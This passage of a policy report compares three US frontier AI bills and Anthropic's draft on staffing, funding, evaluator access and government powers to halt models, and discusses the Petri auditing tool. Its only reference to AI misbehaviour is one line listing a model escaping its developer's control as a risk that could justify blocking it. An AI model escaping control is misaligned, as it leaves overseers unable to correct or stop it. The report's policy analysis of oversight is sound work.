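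Petri was built by Anthropic, one of the companies that outside auditors would use it to audit. Because the code is public, anyone can inspect it, change the scenarios and replace Anthropic's models with others. This addresses the concern about hidden bias in the software fairly well, but auditors still depend on developers for the most capable auditing models. Open-weight models would avoid this dependence, but an auditing model some months behind its target is more likely to miss what the target is doing.

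Automation is the quickest remedy because evaluators can already use it, although it mostly helps with testing models' behaviour. An AI auditor could read ten thousand release records in an afternoon, but only if the company provides them.

### What three bills in Congress would provide

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), except for the last row, which follows from the bills' designs.

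| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Rules for developers | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before an advanced model's release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
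| What it would need most | Verifiers who can judge companies' claims | Enough verifiers to avoid a queue of models | Government teams at every developer |

The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the most access. They would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, so they would reach the unreleased models that outsiders now see only by invitation. The Act would also require the most public staff. Assigning six people to each of seven developers would take 42 staff. At the top federal salary of $195,200, they would cost $8.2 million a year, leaving CAISSI less than $2 million of its present appropriation for everything else.

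Funding is the weak point in what the sponsors have said so far. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises civil penalties, emergency powers and strong government oversight, but gives no figure for staff or funding. Hashim and colleagues give no figure for any of the three bills either. The $100 million a year in Trahan's earlier draft with Jay Obernolte would pay for resident teams and a good deal of testing, if Congress appropriated it.

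Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. But the British institute needed about two years to recruit some 90 technical staff, and it had advantages that CAISSI lacks. If Congress moved the start date up without also speeding up hiring, the government would have the right to place evaluators in every company before it had any to send.

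The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Of the powers in the three bills, this is the clearest example of one that could take effect before the government has the capacity to use it. Halting a model on weak evidence would invite a lawsuit, but gathering strong evidence could take weeks, which is too long in an emergency. At first the secretary would have to rely on warnings from private evaluators or the developers themselves. That is still better than having no power, since developers sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in.

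Another of the act's provisions would require better measurement methods as well as more staff. CAISSI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a limit, the centre would have to measure growth well enough to convince a court, but evaluators still disagree about how to score a single model. The act would also allow limits on development inputs, such as computing power, which an inspector could measure more easily.

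The MONITOR Act would change developers' incentives most. Like drug companies, developers would lose sales if there were too few reviewers, so they would have a strong reason to pay for more. But they would have an equally strong reason to press for quick and easy verification, so the verifiers would need good supervision from the act's first day, by people who also understand the work.

The FRONTIER Act would require the least from the state. It would suit a government that can't yet write and check its own standards, but verifiers might hold each company only to its own promises. All three bills would let states keep stronger laws. If several states required separate audits, the same few firms would have to carry them all out, unless the states accepted one another's reports.

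Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to act. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. Meeting that threshold would require very good evidence, and officials at the Commerce Department would still need enough expertise to judge the report.
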